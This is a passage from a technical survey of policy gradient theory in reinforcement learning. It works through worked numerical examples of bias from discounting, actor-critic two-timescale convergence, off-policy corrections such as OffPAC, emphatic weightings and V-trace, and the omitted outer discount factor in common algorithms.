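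The factor 1 − β goes to zero as β approaches 1, but V_β can grow like 1/(1 − β), so it isn't obvious that the missing term vanishes. *A Function Approximation Approach to Estimation of Policy Gradient for POMDP* (Yu, 2012) briefly explains why g_β still approaches the true gradient. When β is close to 1, V_β(s) is roughly J/(1 − β) plus a finite amount that depends on the state. The J/(1 − β) term is the same in every state, so it acts as a baseline and contributes zero on average.

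Baxter and Bartlett also bound the size of the bias:

‖g_β − ∇J‖ ≤ Cτ(1 − β).

The mixing time τ measures how long the starting state affects the probabilities of the current state. It is the smallest number of steps after which, for any two starting states, the absolute differences between the two probabilities of each current state add up to at most 1/e, about 0.37. The constant C depends on the number of states and on bounds for the rewards and scores. The bias is small when 1/(1 − β), roughly the number of steps the trace covers, is large compared with τ.

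An example with delayed rewards shows the effect of setting β too low. At every step the agent chooses X, which pays 1 immediately, or Y, which pays 1.5 ten steps later. Always choosing Y earns an average of 1.5 per step, and always choosing X earns 1. If the agent chooses X with probability p = σ(θ), the true slope of the average reward with respect to θ is p(1 − p)(1 − 1.5), but the average GPOMDP estimate is p(1 − p)(1 − 1.5β¹⁰).

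| β | 1/(1 − β) | Estimated advantage of X over Y | Final average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | +0.48 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 20 | +0.10 | 1.0 |
| 0.97 | 33 | −0.11 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 100 | −0.36 | 1.5 |

The mixing time is 11 steps, after which earlier actions have no remaining effect. When β is below about 0.96, the agent learns the worse action, and more data would only make that outcome more certain. When β is higher, the estimate is still biased, but the agent learns the better action.

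Raising β increases the variance of the estimate. According to a companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − β)², so going from 0.9 to 0.99 would multiply it by about a hundred.

Sometimes a low β is enough. Baxter and Bartlett tested GPOMDP on a problem with three states, one of which pays a reward. The same action is the best way to reach that state from anywhere, so the action with the highest expected next reward is also the best in the long run. They set β to 0, which ignores all later rewards, and the agent came close to the optimal average reward of 0.8.

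The longer paper contains a bound on the direction of the estimate, for environments that satisfy an extra technical condition. It limits how far the estimate's component along the true gradient can fall short, and the limit is proportional to

(1 − β)/(1 − β|λ₂|) × 1/‖∇J‖,

where |λ₂| is a number below 1 that is close to 1 when the environment mixes slowly. If |λ₂| is 0.9, the first fraction is 0.53 for β = 0.9 and 0.09 for β = 0.99. When the whole bound is below 1, the average estimate is sure to point uphill. But the true gradient is in the denominator, so for a fixed β this guarantee can fail near a stationary point.

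The theorem on shrinking errors suggests raising the discount γ during training. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, studied this for tasks with episodes of limited length and an undiscounted objective. The bias there is at most a constant times 1 − γ, so if 1 − γ shrinks at least as fast as the step size αₜ, the bias meets the theorem's condition and the true gradient tends to zero. With αₜ = 1/t, for example, γ could be 0.99 at the 100th update and 0.9999 at the 10,000th. But Nota's theorem uses the exact average update, and an agent working from samples would also face the higher variance that usually comes with a larger γ.

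### What the critic has to represent

GPOMDP makes a fresh estimate for each new policy, whereas a critic can reuse what it learned under earlier policies, which is useful if the policy changes slowly. In actor-critic methods, the policy (the actor) learns from the critic's estimates while the critic is still learning. Konda and Tsitsiklis proved convergence results for two such methods in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*. The methods minimise a cost, but the results also apply to maximising a reward.

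Their starting point is that the gradient depends on Q only through its weighted products with the scores. The slope of J for parameter i is the inner product

⟨Q, ψᵢ⟩ = Σₛ Σₐ d(s)π(a|s)Q(s,a)ψᵢ(s,a),

where ψᵢ is the i-th component of the score.

The critic's estimate, Q̂, is a weighted sum of features, which are functions of the state and action that are fixed for any given policy. At the least-squares fit, its error is orthogonal to every feature. The gradient is exact if the error is also orthogonal to the scores, so the features must span the scores, meaning that each ψᵢ must equal some weighted sum of features. The compatible critics of Sutton and colleagues are the special case in which the features are the scores.

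The two-action problem shows why this condition matters. Suppose p = 0.5 and the critic has one feature, equal to 1 for the first action and 2 for the second. The best fit gives values of 0.52 and 1.04, which reverses the update. The fitted weight is positive for every p, so the agent would end up with the worse action. If the feature is instead the score, which is 0.5 for the first action and −0.5 for the second, the best fit gives values of 0.1 and −0.1. Both are 0.9 too low, but their difference of 0.2 is correct. Adding the score to the first critic also corrects the update, because a critic with both features can represent the true values of 1.0 and 0.8 exactly.

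The same reasoning applies when the agent can't see the state. The policy's scores depend only on the observation and the action, so the critic needs only the average of Q over the hidden states that could have produced that observation. Yu used this to build an actor-critic alternative to GPOMDP. In experiments, the actor-critic method's gradient estimates were comparable to those of a reduced-variance version of GPOMDP.

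### Two speeds of learning

The critic of Konda and Tsitsiklis uses temporal-difference (TD) learning, which adjusts a prediction using the reward and prediction that follow it. After a step from state s and action a to state s′ and action a′, with reward r, the critic calculates

δ = r − J̄ + Q̂(s′,a′) − Q̂(s,a),

where J̄ is its running estimate of the average reward. It then changes its weights in proportion to δ times a trace of past features. The number λ, from 0 to 1, sets how slowly the trace fades and so how much earlier predictions share in the correction.

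With λ = 1, the trace doesn't fade, but the critic resets it whenever the agent returns to a chosen state. For a fixed policy, this TD(1) critic converges to the least-squares fit described above, so the gradient computed from it is exact. A TD(λ) critic with λ below 1 needs no resets, but it relies more on its own predictions and generally converges to a different fit. Konda and Tsitsiklis show that the resulting bias in the gradient is at most C(1 − λ) for some constant C, which has the same form as the GPOMDP bound.

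The policy keeps changing while the critic learns, so the critic is always somewhat out of date. Konda and Tsitsiklis handle this with two step-size schedules, αₖ for the actor and κₖ for the critic. Each has an infinite sum and a finite sum of squares. In addition,

Σₖ (αₖ/κₖ)ᵈ < ∞ for some d > 0,

which forces the actor's steps to become negligible compared with the critic's. For example, κₖ = k^(−0.6) and αₖ = k^(−0.9) satisfy all the conditions. Both start at 1, but after a million updates the actor's steps are about 63 times smaller than the critic's.

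This is two-timescale learning. The policy changes so slowly relative to the critic that the critic can almost finish learning the right fit for the current policy before the policy moves much. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that the distance between the critic's weights and their target for the current policy tends to zero. They also scale down the actor's steps when the critic's weights are large, so that a poor critic early in training can't move the policy too far.

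### What the actor-critic theorem guarantees

Theorem 3.4 of Konda and Tsitsiklis has two parts, both of which hold with probability 1:

- With a TD(1) critic, the lower limit of ‖∇J(θₖ)‖ is zero.
- For any ε > 0, there is a λ close enough to 1 that, with a TD(λ) critic, the lower limit of ‖∇J(θₖ)‖ is less than ε.

The proof adds up the changes in J over long stretches of updates. Apart from errors that fade away, the gain over a stretch is at least the sum of

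αₖ(‖∇J‖² − C(1 − λ)‖∇J‖).

Suppose C(1 − λ) is 0.1. When the length of the gradient is 0.3, the expression in brackets is 0.09 − 0.03 = 0.06, so J rises. When the length is 0.05, the expression is −0.0025, and J may fall. If the length stayed above 0.1 by some fixed margin, J would rise without limit, which is impossible because the average reward is bounded. The length must therefore repeatedly fall below 0.1 or come arbitrarily close to it. With TD(1) the bias term is absent, so the same argument shows that the length must repeatedly come arbitrarily close to 0.

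The second part does not say which λ to use, because C depends on the environment and is usually unknown. Nor does it promise a gradient of zero for any fixed λ below 1. (Later work gives explicit bounds for bias that does not vanish.)

The theorem also requires the critic's features to remain distinguishable under every policy the parameters can represent. In the two-action problem, the variance of any bounded feature is at most a constant times p(1 − p), which goes to zero as the policy becomes deterministic. The theorem therefore covers this problem only if each action's probability stays above some positive minimum.

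A lower limit of zero for the gradient's length is a weaker result than a limit of zero. It means that the length comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again but may grow in between, whereas a limit of zero means that the length eventually stays close to zero. For example, if the length at update k were |sin(ln k)|, it would be almost zero at update 535, back at 1 around update 2,576, and almost zero again at update 12,392. These swings would become slower but never smaller, so the lower limit would be zero and there would be no limit.

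The theorem of Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis rules out such swings, because the errors shrink fast enough for J to converge. Konda and Tsitsiklis prove that the critic's lag disappears, but not how fast. The losses caused by the lag might sum to infinity, in which case J might never converge. An agent that stops after a fixed number of updates could therefore stop while the gradient is large, and it has only noisy estimates of the gradient with which to detect this.

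## 2012 to 2022: learning from another policy's data

All the convergence proofs so far assume that the data come from the current policy. Each update changes the policy, so the agent has to discard its old data and collect more. Off-policy methods can reuse old data, and they can also learn from a human demonstrator or a policy that explores at random. Below, π is the current policy and μ is the data policy, which generated the data.

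### Two wrong distributions

Data from μ contain both states and actions in the wrong proportions. The importance ratio ρ = π(a|s)/μ(a|s) corrects the actions, since for any quantity f,

Σₐ μ(a|s) ρ(s,a) f(s,a) = Σₐ π(a|s) f(s,a).

The average over μ's actions becomes the average over π's, provided that μ sometimes takes every action that π might take.

The states are harder to correct because the chance of reaching a state depends on every action before it. The environment's probabilities are the same under both policies, so they cancel in the ratio of a whole trajectory's probabilities, leaving ρ₀ρ₁ρ₂…, with one factor per step. Multiplying a trajectory's REINFORCE estimate by this product makes it unbiased again.

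Weighting returns by these ratios can greatly increase the variance of the estimate. Suppose that in every state π takes two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, while μ takes them with probabilities 0.2 and 0.8. The ratios π/μ are 4.5 and 0.125. Their average under μ is 1, and their average square is 0.2 × 4.5² + 0.8 × 0.125² = 4.06. Over T steps, a trajectory's weight is the product of its ratios. The average weight is still 1, but the average square is 4.06ᵀ, which is about 1.2 million after ten steps. At that length, fewer than one trajectory in 150 has a weight above 1, and those few supply most of the average. A small batch will usually contain none of them, so the estimate will usually be far too small.

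The variance of the importance weights grows with trajectory length, even when the policies are similar. If π chooses evenly between two actions and μ chooses them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the average squared weight is 1.04 for one step and 59 for a hundred steps.

### OffPAC and the term it drops

Degris, White and Sutton (2012), in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic*, avoided the long product by correcting the actions and leaving the states alone. Their algorithm, OffPAC, maximises

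J(θ) = Σₛ d_μ(s)V(s),

where d_μ(s) is the long-run share of time that the data policy spends in state s, and V(s) is the value of s under the current policy. This objective suits an agent that might switch to the new policy at any moment while following the old one. It differs from the expected return from the start of an episode.

The product rule splits the gradient of J into two parts:

∇J = Σₛ d_μ(s) Σₐ [∇π(a|s)Q(s,a) + π(a|s)∇Q(s,a)].

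In the on-policy proof, the second part, which contains ∇Q, is expanded into the gradient of the next state's value, and repeating this expansion gives the correct state weights. Degris and colleagues considered ∇Q too difficult to estimate step by step from off-policy data, so OffPAC omits the second part. The remaining semi-gradient accounts for the effect of changing an action's probability in one state but ignores how that change affects the values of earlier states.

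In its simplest form, OffPAC updates the policy by

θ ← θ + αρ∇log π(a|s)[r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s)],

where V̂ is a critic trained on the same data. Only one ratio appears, so its size is at most 1 divided by the smallest probability that μ gives any action.

Degris and colleagues first published a general guarantee that a small enough step along the semi-gradient never lowers J, and that every stationary point of J is also a stationary point of the semi-gradient. Hamid Reza Maei found a problem with the theory, and an erratum restricted it to tabular policies, which have separate parameters for each state.

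The erratum describes two mistakes. The semi-gradient is not the gradient of any objective, so the usual argument for convergence does not apply. The proof also assumed that an improvement on average over the states in d_μ would also be one over the states that follow. This can fail if the two state distributions differ and one parameter affects several states.

With a tabular policy, each state has its own parameters, so the policy in one state can improve without getting worse in another. At a stationary point, each state's contribution to the gradient is individually zero and remains zero under any weighting. A wrong but positive weight therefore changes how quickly a state learns without moving the stationary points.

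The corrected theory does not cover the experiments, because their policies shared parameters between states. Degris and colleagues trained on data from a uniformly random policy in three control problems. OffPAC performed best in all three, and in one of them, a continuous grid world, it was the only one of the four algorithms that reliably learned to reach the goal.

### Two rooms that look the same

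*An Off-policy Policy Gradient Theorem Using Emphatic Weightings* (Imani, Graves and White, 2018) presents a problem in which the semi-gradient fails even with exact action values. The problem has three states, here called the start, room 1 and room 2. From the start, going left leads to room 1 and going right leads to room 2, with no reward for either. In room 1, going left gives a reward of 2 and going right gives 0. In room 2, going left gives 0 and going right gives 1. The episode then ends. Rewards are not discounted.

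The policy can't tell the rooms apart, so it has to go left with the same probability, q, in both. It goes left from the start with probability p. The best policy always goes left and earns 2 per episode, while a policy that always goes right earns 1.

The data policy goes left a quarter of the time everywhere. It therefore spends half its steps at the start, 0.125 of them in room 1 and 0.375 in room 2. The values of the three states under the current policy are 2pq + (1 − p)(1 − q), 2q and 1 − q, so OffPAC's objective is

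J = 1.5pq − 0.5p − 0.625q + 0.875.

Always going left gives J = 1.25, the maximum, and always going right gives 0.875. Imani and colleagues started the policy close to the optimum, at p = q = 0.9, where J is 1.08.

Raising q gains 2 per visit to room 1 and loses 1 per visit to room 2. The sign of the update depends on how much weight each room gets:

| | Effect of raising q | Semi-gradient weight | Contribution | True weight | Contribution |
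|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room 1 | +2 | 0.125 | +0.250 | 0.575 | +1.150 |
| Room 2 | −1 | 0.375 | −0.375 | 0.425 | −0.425 |
| Total | | | −0.125 | | +0.725 |

The true slope for q is positive because the current policy usually goes from the start to room 1, so a better choice there also raises the value of the start. The semi-gradient leaves out this effect. Its total slope for q is −0.125 whatever p and q are, so q always falls. In the start state, both methods use the same slope for p, 1.5q − 0.5. This is positive while q is above 1/3, so p at first rises towards 1. Once q drops below 1/3, room 2 becomes more valuable than room 1, and p falls as well.

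Following the semi-gradient therefore leads to a policy that always goes right. With small, exact steps, J rises slightly, drops to about 0.44 while the agent is still going to room 1 and choosing badly there, and then recovers to 0.875. Following the true gradient from the same starting policy raises J to 1.25. Imani and colleagues found the same two outcomes in their experiments, which averaged 30 runs.

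Always going right is also a local maximum of J, since a small increase in p or q from zero lowers J. A method that follows the true gradient could therefore also end there if it started nearby. But the semi-gradient method reaches this worse policy from any starting point with p and q strictly between 0 and 1, even one near the best policy.

Graves, Imani and colleagues (2021) based a proof on this experiment in *Off-Policy Actor-Critic with Emphatic Weightings*. In the original problem, the parameters grow without bound as the policy becomes deterministic, so the problem has no finite stationary point to examine. To keep every action probability strictly between 0 and 1, they added a bonus of τ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness.

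With τ = 0.1, for example, the semi-gradient has a single stationary point, at q = 0.076 and p = 0.0004. At the optimum, the probabilities q and p are both above 0.999.

The proof shows that at any stationary point of the true objective, the semi-gradient for q is proportional to 0.25 − p. It is therefore zero only if the current policy goes left from the start as often as the data policy does. The other conditions for a stationary point rule this out for every positive τ except one. Graves and colleagues give the exception as about 0.278, but solving their two equations with natural logarithms throughout gives 1/(4 ln 3), or about 0.228. At that value, the current policy coincides with the data policy. For every other positive τ, semi-gradient updates can't settle at any stationary point of the objective, including the best one.

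They also explain the failure in another way. At any moment, the semi-gradient equals the true gradient of an objective with different state weights. At p = 0.9, the weight of room 1 in that objective is −0.325, so lowering the value of room 1 increases the objective.

### What emphatic weighting corrects and costs

The true weights in the table are emphatic weightings. Imani and colleagues proved that the exact gradient of J is

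∇J = Σₛ m(s) Σₐ ∇π(a|s)Q(s,a),

for any differentiable policy, with or without shared parameters. The weight of a state s′ is

m(s′) = d_μ(s′)i(s′) + γ Σₛ Σₐ m(s)π(a|s)P(s′|s,a).

The first term is the state's share of the data, multiplied by an optional "interest" i(s′) that sets how much the state's value matters. The second term adds weight from every state that leads to s′ under the current policy. For Room 1, the first term is 0.125 and the second is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, which comes from the start, so the total is 0.575.

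An agent can estimate these weights without knowing the environment's rules. Their algorithm, ACE (Actor-Critic with Emphatic weightings), keeps a running number

Fₜ = γρₜ₋₁Fₜ₋₁ + iₜ

and multiplies each policy update by it. With an interest of 1 everywhere, F is 1 at the start. After going left, for which the ratio is 0.9/0.25 = 3.6, it is 4.6 in room 1. After going right it is 1.13 in room 2. The data still contain three visits to room 2 for each visit to room 1, but a visit to room 1 now counts about four times as much.

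This gives an unbiased gradient for a fixed policy if the advantage estimates are unbiased too. But F contains the product of past ratios that OffPAC was designed to avoid, so its variance can be very high. F also becomes biased during training because its older ratios come from earlier versions of the policy.

ACE weights each state by (1 − η)d_μ(s)i(s) + ηm(s), where η controls the blend of the two methods. When the interest i(s) is 1 in every state, η = 0 gives OffPAC and η = 1 gives the full gradient. When Imani and colleagues started with a policy that gave each action equal probability, η = 0.5 was enough to reach the optimum, and η = 0.25 did much better than η = 0.

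In the two-room problem, when p is close to 1, the update for q is proportional to η − 0.125, so the algorithm moves toward the best policy only if η is above 0.125. Graves and colleagues suggest a default of 0.1 because small values often worked best in their experiments, but in this problem that default would still move the agent away from the best policy.

The larger experiments suggest that variance was a bigger problem than outdated ratios. On Puddle World, a navigation task, Graves and colleagues recomputed every past ratio with the current policy. This removed the bias they caused when outdated, but made little difference in most comparisons. Training a separate function to predict the emphatic weights helped more. This version matched or beat OffPAC on Puddle World and on Mountain Car, in which an underpowered car must climb out of a valley.

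Learned weights bring back some bias, though. If the function that produces them could only give every state the same weight, the algorithm would be OffPAC with a different step size.

Graves and colleagues also built a grid world with two identical-looking rooms, in which the data policy favours the room with the smaller reward. OffPAC still learned a final policy about as good as the one from ACE with learned weights when both used the better of two critics. The counterexample shows that the semi-gradient can fail badly, but gives little evidence of how often it does. A neural network with enough capacity to distinguish the important states may behave much like a tabular representation.

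Other researchers proved convergence for off-policy methods with shared parameters. *Convergent Actor-Critic Algorithms Under Off-Policy Training and Function Approximation* (Maei, 2018) presented an algorithm whose average policy update equals the gradient of its objective. The algorithm also keeps a running number that multiplies past ratios, so it has the same source of variance. Graves and colleagues report that Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved convergence for a method that learns the emphatic weights with a second critic.

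### V-trace and the policy in between

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) had a milder version of the problem in *IMPALA*, a system in which many machines collect data while a central learner updates the policy. By the time the data arrive, the policy that produced them is slightly out of date. Their correction, V-trace, limits the variance by clipping the ratios. Starting from state s₀, its estimate of the return is

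v(s₀) = V̂(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ(c₀c₁…cₜ₋₁) ρ̂ₜ[rₜ + γV̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)],

where ρ̂ₜ is the ratio at step t with a maximum of ρ̄, and each c is a ratio with a maximum of c̄. The product of the c's controls how far later surprises affect the estimate. Clipping it changes the speed and variance of learning but not the value at which the critic settles. The other clip, ρ̄, does change that value.

With a table, the critic stops changing when its average correction in every state is zero:

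Σₐ min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s)) [Q(s,a) − V(s)] = 0.

Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into probabilities. The critic has therefore learned the exact value of a different policy, which takes each action with probability proportional to min(ρ̄μ, π).

For a current policy of (0.9, 0.1), a data policy of (0.2, 0.8) and ρ̄ = 1, the two minimums are 0.2 and 0.1. They sum to 0.3, so the intermediate policy is (0.67, 0.33). If the first action pays 1 and the second pays nothing, the current policy is worth 0.9, but V-trace converges to 0.67. More data would not change this. The clip level determines where between the two policies the answer lies:

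| Clip level ρ̄ | Intermediate policy | Value learned | Variance of the clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.20, 0.80) | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.67, 0.33) | 0.67 | 0.12 |
| 2 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| 4.5 or more | (0.90, 0.10) | 0.90 | 3.06 |

When the two policies are the same, every ratio is 1 and clipping at 1 has no effect. The bias is therefore small when the data are only slightly out of date, as Espeholt and colleagues intended.

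A larger gap can reverse a decision. Suppose an agent can take 0.75 at once or go on to the choice just described. Going on is worth 0.9, but V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 estimates its value at 0.67, so the agent learns to take the 0.75.

This mistake need not be permanent. If the data policy stays the same and still chooses to go on, the agent keeps learning about the second choice. Once the agent's probability of taking the better action there rises above 0.933, the V-trace value rises above 0.75 and going on looks better again. In general, the bias disappears as the current policy becomes deterministic, provided the data policy sometimes takes the same actions. But if the data come from recent versions of the same agent, they may stop including the second choice before this happens.

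Clipping also makes the average policy update depend on the baseline, because V-trace multiplies the score by the clipped ratio and the average of that product isn't zero. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, the average update to the log-odds of the better action is +0.067 if the critic has converged to 0.67. If the critic's estimate is −0.5, perhaps early in training, the average update is −0.015, which makes the better action less likely. With unclipped ratios, the average update would be +0.09 for either baseline.

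Like OffPAC, V-trace doesn't correct the weighting of states in its policy update. Espeholt and colleagues proved that its value estimates converge for a fixed policy, but this doesn't establish what policy the algorithm will learn.

*Finite-Sample Analysis of Off-Policy Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm* (2021) contains such a result for a related method with a tabular policy. The method applies V-trace's clipping to action values and combines the resulting critic with the natural policy gradient. With suitable settings, it converges to a globally optimal policy, and the number of samples required for an error of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³. The exact natural gradient step for a softmax table adds a multiple of each action's advantage to that action's own parameter. The weights of the states cancel out of this step, so it is unaffected by the data policy visiting states in the wrong proportions.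 This cancellation would not occur in the two rooms, because they share one parameter.

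## 2014 to 2026: the omitted discount factor

Even with on-policy data, most programs weight states wrongly because they leave out a discount factor. Written as an average over episodes, the gradient of the discounted return is

∇J = E[Σₜ γᵗ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ,aₜ)].

Most implementations estimate this instead:

F = E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ) Q(sₜ,aₜ)].

The first formula discounts twice. The discount inside Q shrinks rewards that come long after an action, and the outer factor γᵗ shrinks the weight of actions that come long after the start of the episode. F keeps the discount inside Q but drops γᵗ, so an action at step 500 counts as much as the first action. With γ = 0.99, its correct weight would be 0.0066.

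Dropping the factor helps an agent learn from the later steps of long episodes. With γ = 0.99, the first 300 steps of a 1,000-step episode carry 95% of the total weight, so an agent trained with the factor would learn almost nothing from the other 700.

### Natural actor-critics and the average reward

*Bias in Natural Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Thomas, 2014) showed that several popular algorithms omitted the discount factor when weighting states. Natural actor-critics fit a compatible critic and use its parameters as the natural policy gradient. For the discounted return, the fit should weight each state by its discounted visit frequency. NAC-LSTD, eNAC and INAC used the undiscounted frequency, although the gradient estimates of the first two had been described as unbiased when they were introduced.

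In one of the test problems, the state is a number that starts at 0 and rises by 0.01 per step until it reaches 1, whatever the agent does. At each step the agent picks a number and is penalized by the squared distance between that number and the state. Its policy has one parameter θ, the average number it picks. Without discounting, the best θ is about 0.5. With γ = 0.995 it is 0.45, and with γ = 0.5 it is 0.01, because nearly all the weight falls on the first few steps. The corrected algorithms found the best θ for each γ, while the uncorrected ones stayed near 0.5.

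The uncorrected answer is the right one for an agent that cares about all steps equally. Thomas proved a version of this for tasks that never end. There, the average reward per step equals (1 − γ)Σ d(s)V(s), where d(s) is the long-run share of time in state s and V is the discounted value. By the product rule, its gradient is

(1 − γ)[Σₛ d(s)∇V(s) + Σₛ V(s)∇d(s)].

The uncorrected algorithms follow only the first sum. The second sum is essentially the term that GPOMDP leaves out. If it is zero, as it is when the policy doesn't affect which states occur, the uncorrected algorithms follow the natural gradient of the average reward.

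When the policy does influence the states, the update may match neither objective. *Finite-Time Analysis of Importance-Corrected Momentum Actor-Critic over a Markovian Trajectory* (2026) contains an example with two states, 0 and 1, in which the agent's action becomes the next state. Action 1 pays 0.25 in state 1 and costs 0.75 in state 0, and action 0 pays nothing. The agent starts in state 0, chooses action 1 with the same probability p in both states, and uses γ = 0.5. Leaving out positive factors, the exact slopes are

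- p − 0.75 for the discounted return,
- 2p − 0.75 for the average reward,
- 1.5p − 0.75 for the usual update.

At p = 0.5 the usual update is zero, although both objectives still have a slope there. Starting on either side of that point, small exact steps lead to these policies:

| Starting p | Discounted gradient | Average-reward gradient | Usual update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | Always 0 | Always 1 | Always 0 |
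| 0.60 | Always 0 | Always 1 | Always 1 |

Always choosing 0 gives zero reward. Always choosing 1 gives a discounted return of −0.5 but a long-run average reward of 0.25 per step. Starting from 0.45, the update ends at always choosing 0, which is worse for the average reward. Starting from 0.60, it ends at always choosing 1, which is worse for the discounted return. The starting state has no effect after one step, so slow mixing isn't the cause.

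Thomas left open whether the usual update is, in general, the gradient of some other objective. The corrected algorithms, which restore the discount factor, use data so poorly that Thomas called them "of little practical value" and recommended them only when the discounted objective is essential.

### A test for gradients

Nota and Thomas settled the question for tasks with episodes. (Their revision of October 2026 corrects some of the mathematical statements but keeps the main result and the counterexamples.) They began by rewriting the update as

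F = Σₛ w(s)∇V(s), with w(s) = Pr(s₀ = s) + (1 − γ) Σ Pr(sₜ = s),

where the last sum runs over all steps after the first.

These weights follow from the form of ∇V(s), which is a sum of local terms, one for each state the agent may visit from s onwards, discounted by γ per step. In F, every visit must have a weight of 1. Suppose γ = 0.9. The gradient of the starting state's value gives a visit at step 2 a weight of γ² = 0.81. Adding 0.1 times the gradient of the value at step 1 contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and adding 0.1 times the gradient of the value at step 2 contributes 0.1, which brings the total to 1. The weights for a visit at any later step also add up to 1.

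F therefore treats the weights w(s) as fixed, although they too depend on the policy. This is the same kind of omission as in the off-policy semi-gradient.

The test for whether such an update is a gradient comes from calculus. If F is the gradient of a smooth objective, its cross derivatives must agree: the effect of θ₂ on the slope for θ₁ must equal the effect of θ₁ on the slope for θ₂. Nota and Thomas applied the test to the problem with A and B, where the agent earns 1 by going twice. The two components are

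F_A = γσ′(θ_A)σ(θ_B) and F_B = σ(θ_A)σ′(θ_B).

Differentiating F_A with respect to θ_B gives γσ′(θ_A)σ′(θ_B), and differentiating F_B with respect to θ_A gives the same product without γ. The difference is

(1 − γ)σ′(θ_A)σ′(θ_B),

which is positive at every finite θ if γ is below 1. No objective has F as its gradient, even in a small region of the parameter space.

Suppose γ = 0.9 and the probability of going rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in both states. If it rises in A first and then in B, the slopes add up to a supposed gain of 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.375. If it rises in B first, they add up to 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.366. Both orders start and end at the same policies, so the two totals would be equal if the slopes came from a real objective.

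An update that fails this test can still work. Both components of F are positive here, so the agent still learns to always go. Nota and Thomas point to temporal-difference learning as another example. Its average update is not generally a gradient either, but it converges for a fixed policy under standard conditions when the critic is linear in its features.

The theorem covers only the update summed over an episode, with data from the current policy and exact action values. It doesn't cover natural gradients, replayed data or entropy bonuses. It also doesn't rule out algorithms that build a temporary objective for each batch of data and follow its gradient, because the data stay fixed during those steps. The theorem shows that the update need not be a gradient, but it can be one in some cases, such as one-step episodes, where there is no outer discount to omit.

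### Exact updates that lead to the worst policy

The second result of Nota and Thomas is more alarming. Each episode has three steps, and the agent chooses "up" with probability p = σ(θ) at every one of them. With γ = 0, the steps contribute the following to F:

| Step | Reward for up | Reward for down | Contribution to F |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −1 | 2p(1 − p) |
| 2 | −2, then +100 at step 3 | +2, then −100 at step 3 | −4p(1 − p) |
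| 3 | No effect | No effect | 0 |

An agent with γ = 0 considers only the next reward, so at step 2 it prefers down. The true discounted gradient gives that step zero weight because it comes after the start. F gives it full weight, and the total is −2p(1 − p).

The expected discounted return is 2p − 1, and the undiscounted return is 198p − 99. Both rise with p, but every update lowers θ. Because F isn't zero at any finite θ and the step sizes add up to infinity, θ diverges to minus infinity and the policy converges to always choosing down. The returns tend to −1 and −99, the lowest any policy can get. Always choosing up would earn 1 and 99.

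This example has no sampling noise, and every action value is exact for γ = 0. F is also a gradient here, since with a single parameter, −2p(1 − p) is the gradient of −2p. The update fails because it ascends −2p, which is the wrong objective.

The shared parameter matters because, with a separate parameter for each state, the agent would learn to choose up at step 1 and down at step 2, for a discounted return of 1, the best possible. Its undiscounted return would be −97, but that reflects the familiar short-sightedness of a low discount factor, which Nota and Thomas illustrate with a separate example. States share parameters whenever the agent can't tell them apart, and in almost any neural network.

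A discount factor of zero is extreme, and this particular problem is easy to repair. For general γ the update is (200γ − 2)p(1 − p), so any γ above 0.01 leads to the best policy. But Nota and Thomas point out that longer episodes allow similar failures at 0.99 or higher. One way to build such a case is to put the second choice 100 steps after the first, and the reward of ±100 another 500 steps later. With γ = 0.99, and again leaving out p(1 − p), the slopes are then

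- +1.02 for the discounted return,
- +198 for the undiscounted return,
- −0.69 for the usual update.

The agent again ends up always choosing down, which is the worst policy for both objectives among those with one shared parameter. Raising γ to 0.991 is enough to reverse the outcome, but an agent learning from samples would have no obvious way to detect this.

### What eight papers wrote about it

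Nota and Thomas also checked how researchers described their updates for every policy gradient algorithm in stable-baselines, a popular code library: A3C (with its variant A2C), ACER, ACKTR, DDPG, PPO, TD3, TRPO and SAC. All eight algorithms omit the outer discount, but only one of the eight papers mentions that its update departs from the discounted policy gradient.

Two papers contain errors about the gradient. The A3C paper describes the score times the discounted return from step t as an unbiased estimate of the gradient of that expected return. The ACKTR paper gives the formula without γᵗ as the gradient of the discounted objective. A paper on SAC cites Thomas for the statement that such methods optimise the average reward, but omits the condition that result depends on. Nota and Thomas judged the wording of three more papers misleading.

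These findings are about what the papers state. They don't show that the eight algorithms perform badly, or even that all eight follow F, since several use replayed data, rescaled gradients or entropy bonuses. Nota and Thomas acknowledge that methods without the factor have worked well in practice and call the reason an open question.

### The undiscounted return as the target

Part of the answer may be that few people want to maximise the discounted return. Researchers usually report the undiscounted return, and for that objective the outer factor is 1 at every step, so omitting it introduces no bias. The bias then comes from the discount inside Q.

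Nota worked out how large this bias is. An expected reward is the difference between a state's value and the discounted value of the next state:

E[rₜ] = E[V(sₜ) − γV(sₜ₊₁)].

When this is summed over an episode, the value of the starting state appears once, and the value of every later state appears twice, with weights 1 and −γ. The undiscounted return is therefore Σ w(s)V(s), with the same weights w(s) as in F. In the problem with A and B, where γ = 0.9 and the agent goes with probability 0.5 in A and 0.8 in B, w is 1 for A and 0.05 for B. The sum is 0.36 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is the probability of going twice.

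Differentiating with the product rule gives

∇(undiscounted return) = Σₛ w(s)∇V(s) + Σₛ V(s)∇w(s).

The first sum is F, so the second is the error. The error has a factor of 1 − γ because the policy doesn't affect where the agent starts, and the rest of w has that factor. In the example, the true undiscounted slopes are 0.2 for θ_A and 0.08 for θ_B, while F gives 0.18 and 0.08. The missing 0.02 is the product of 1 − γ (0.1), the value of B (0.8), and the rate at which θ_A changes the chance of reaching B (0.25).

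Nota bounds the length of the error vector by

(1 − γ) × |S| × V_max × L_d,

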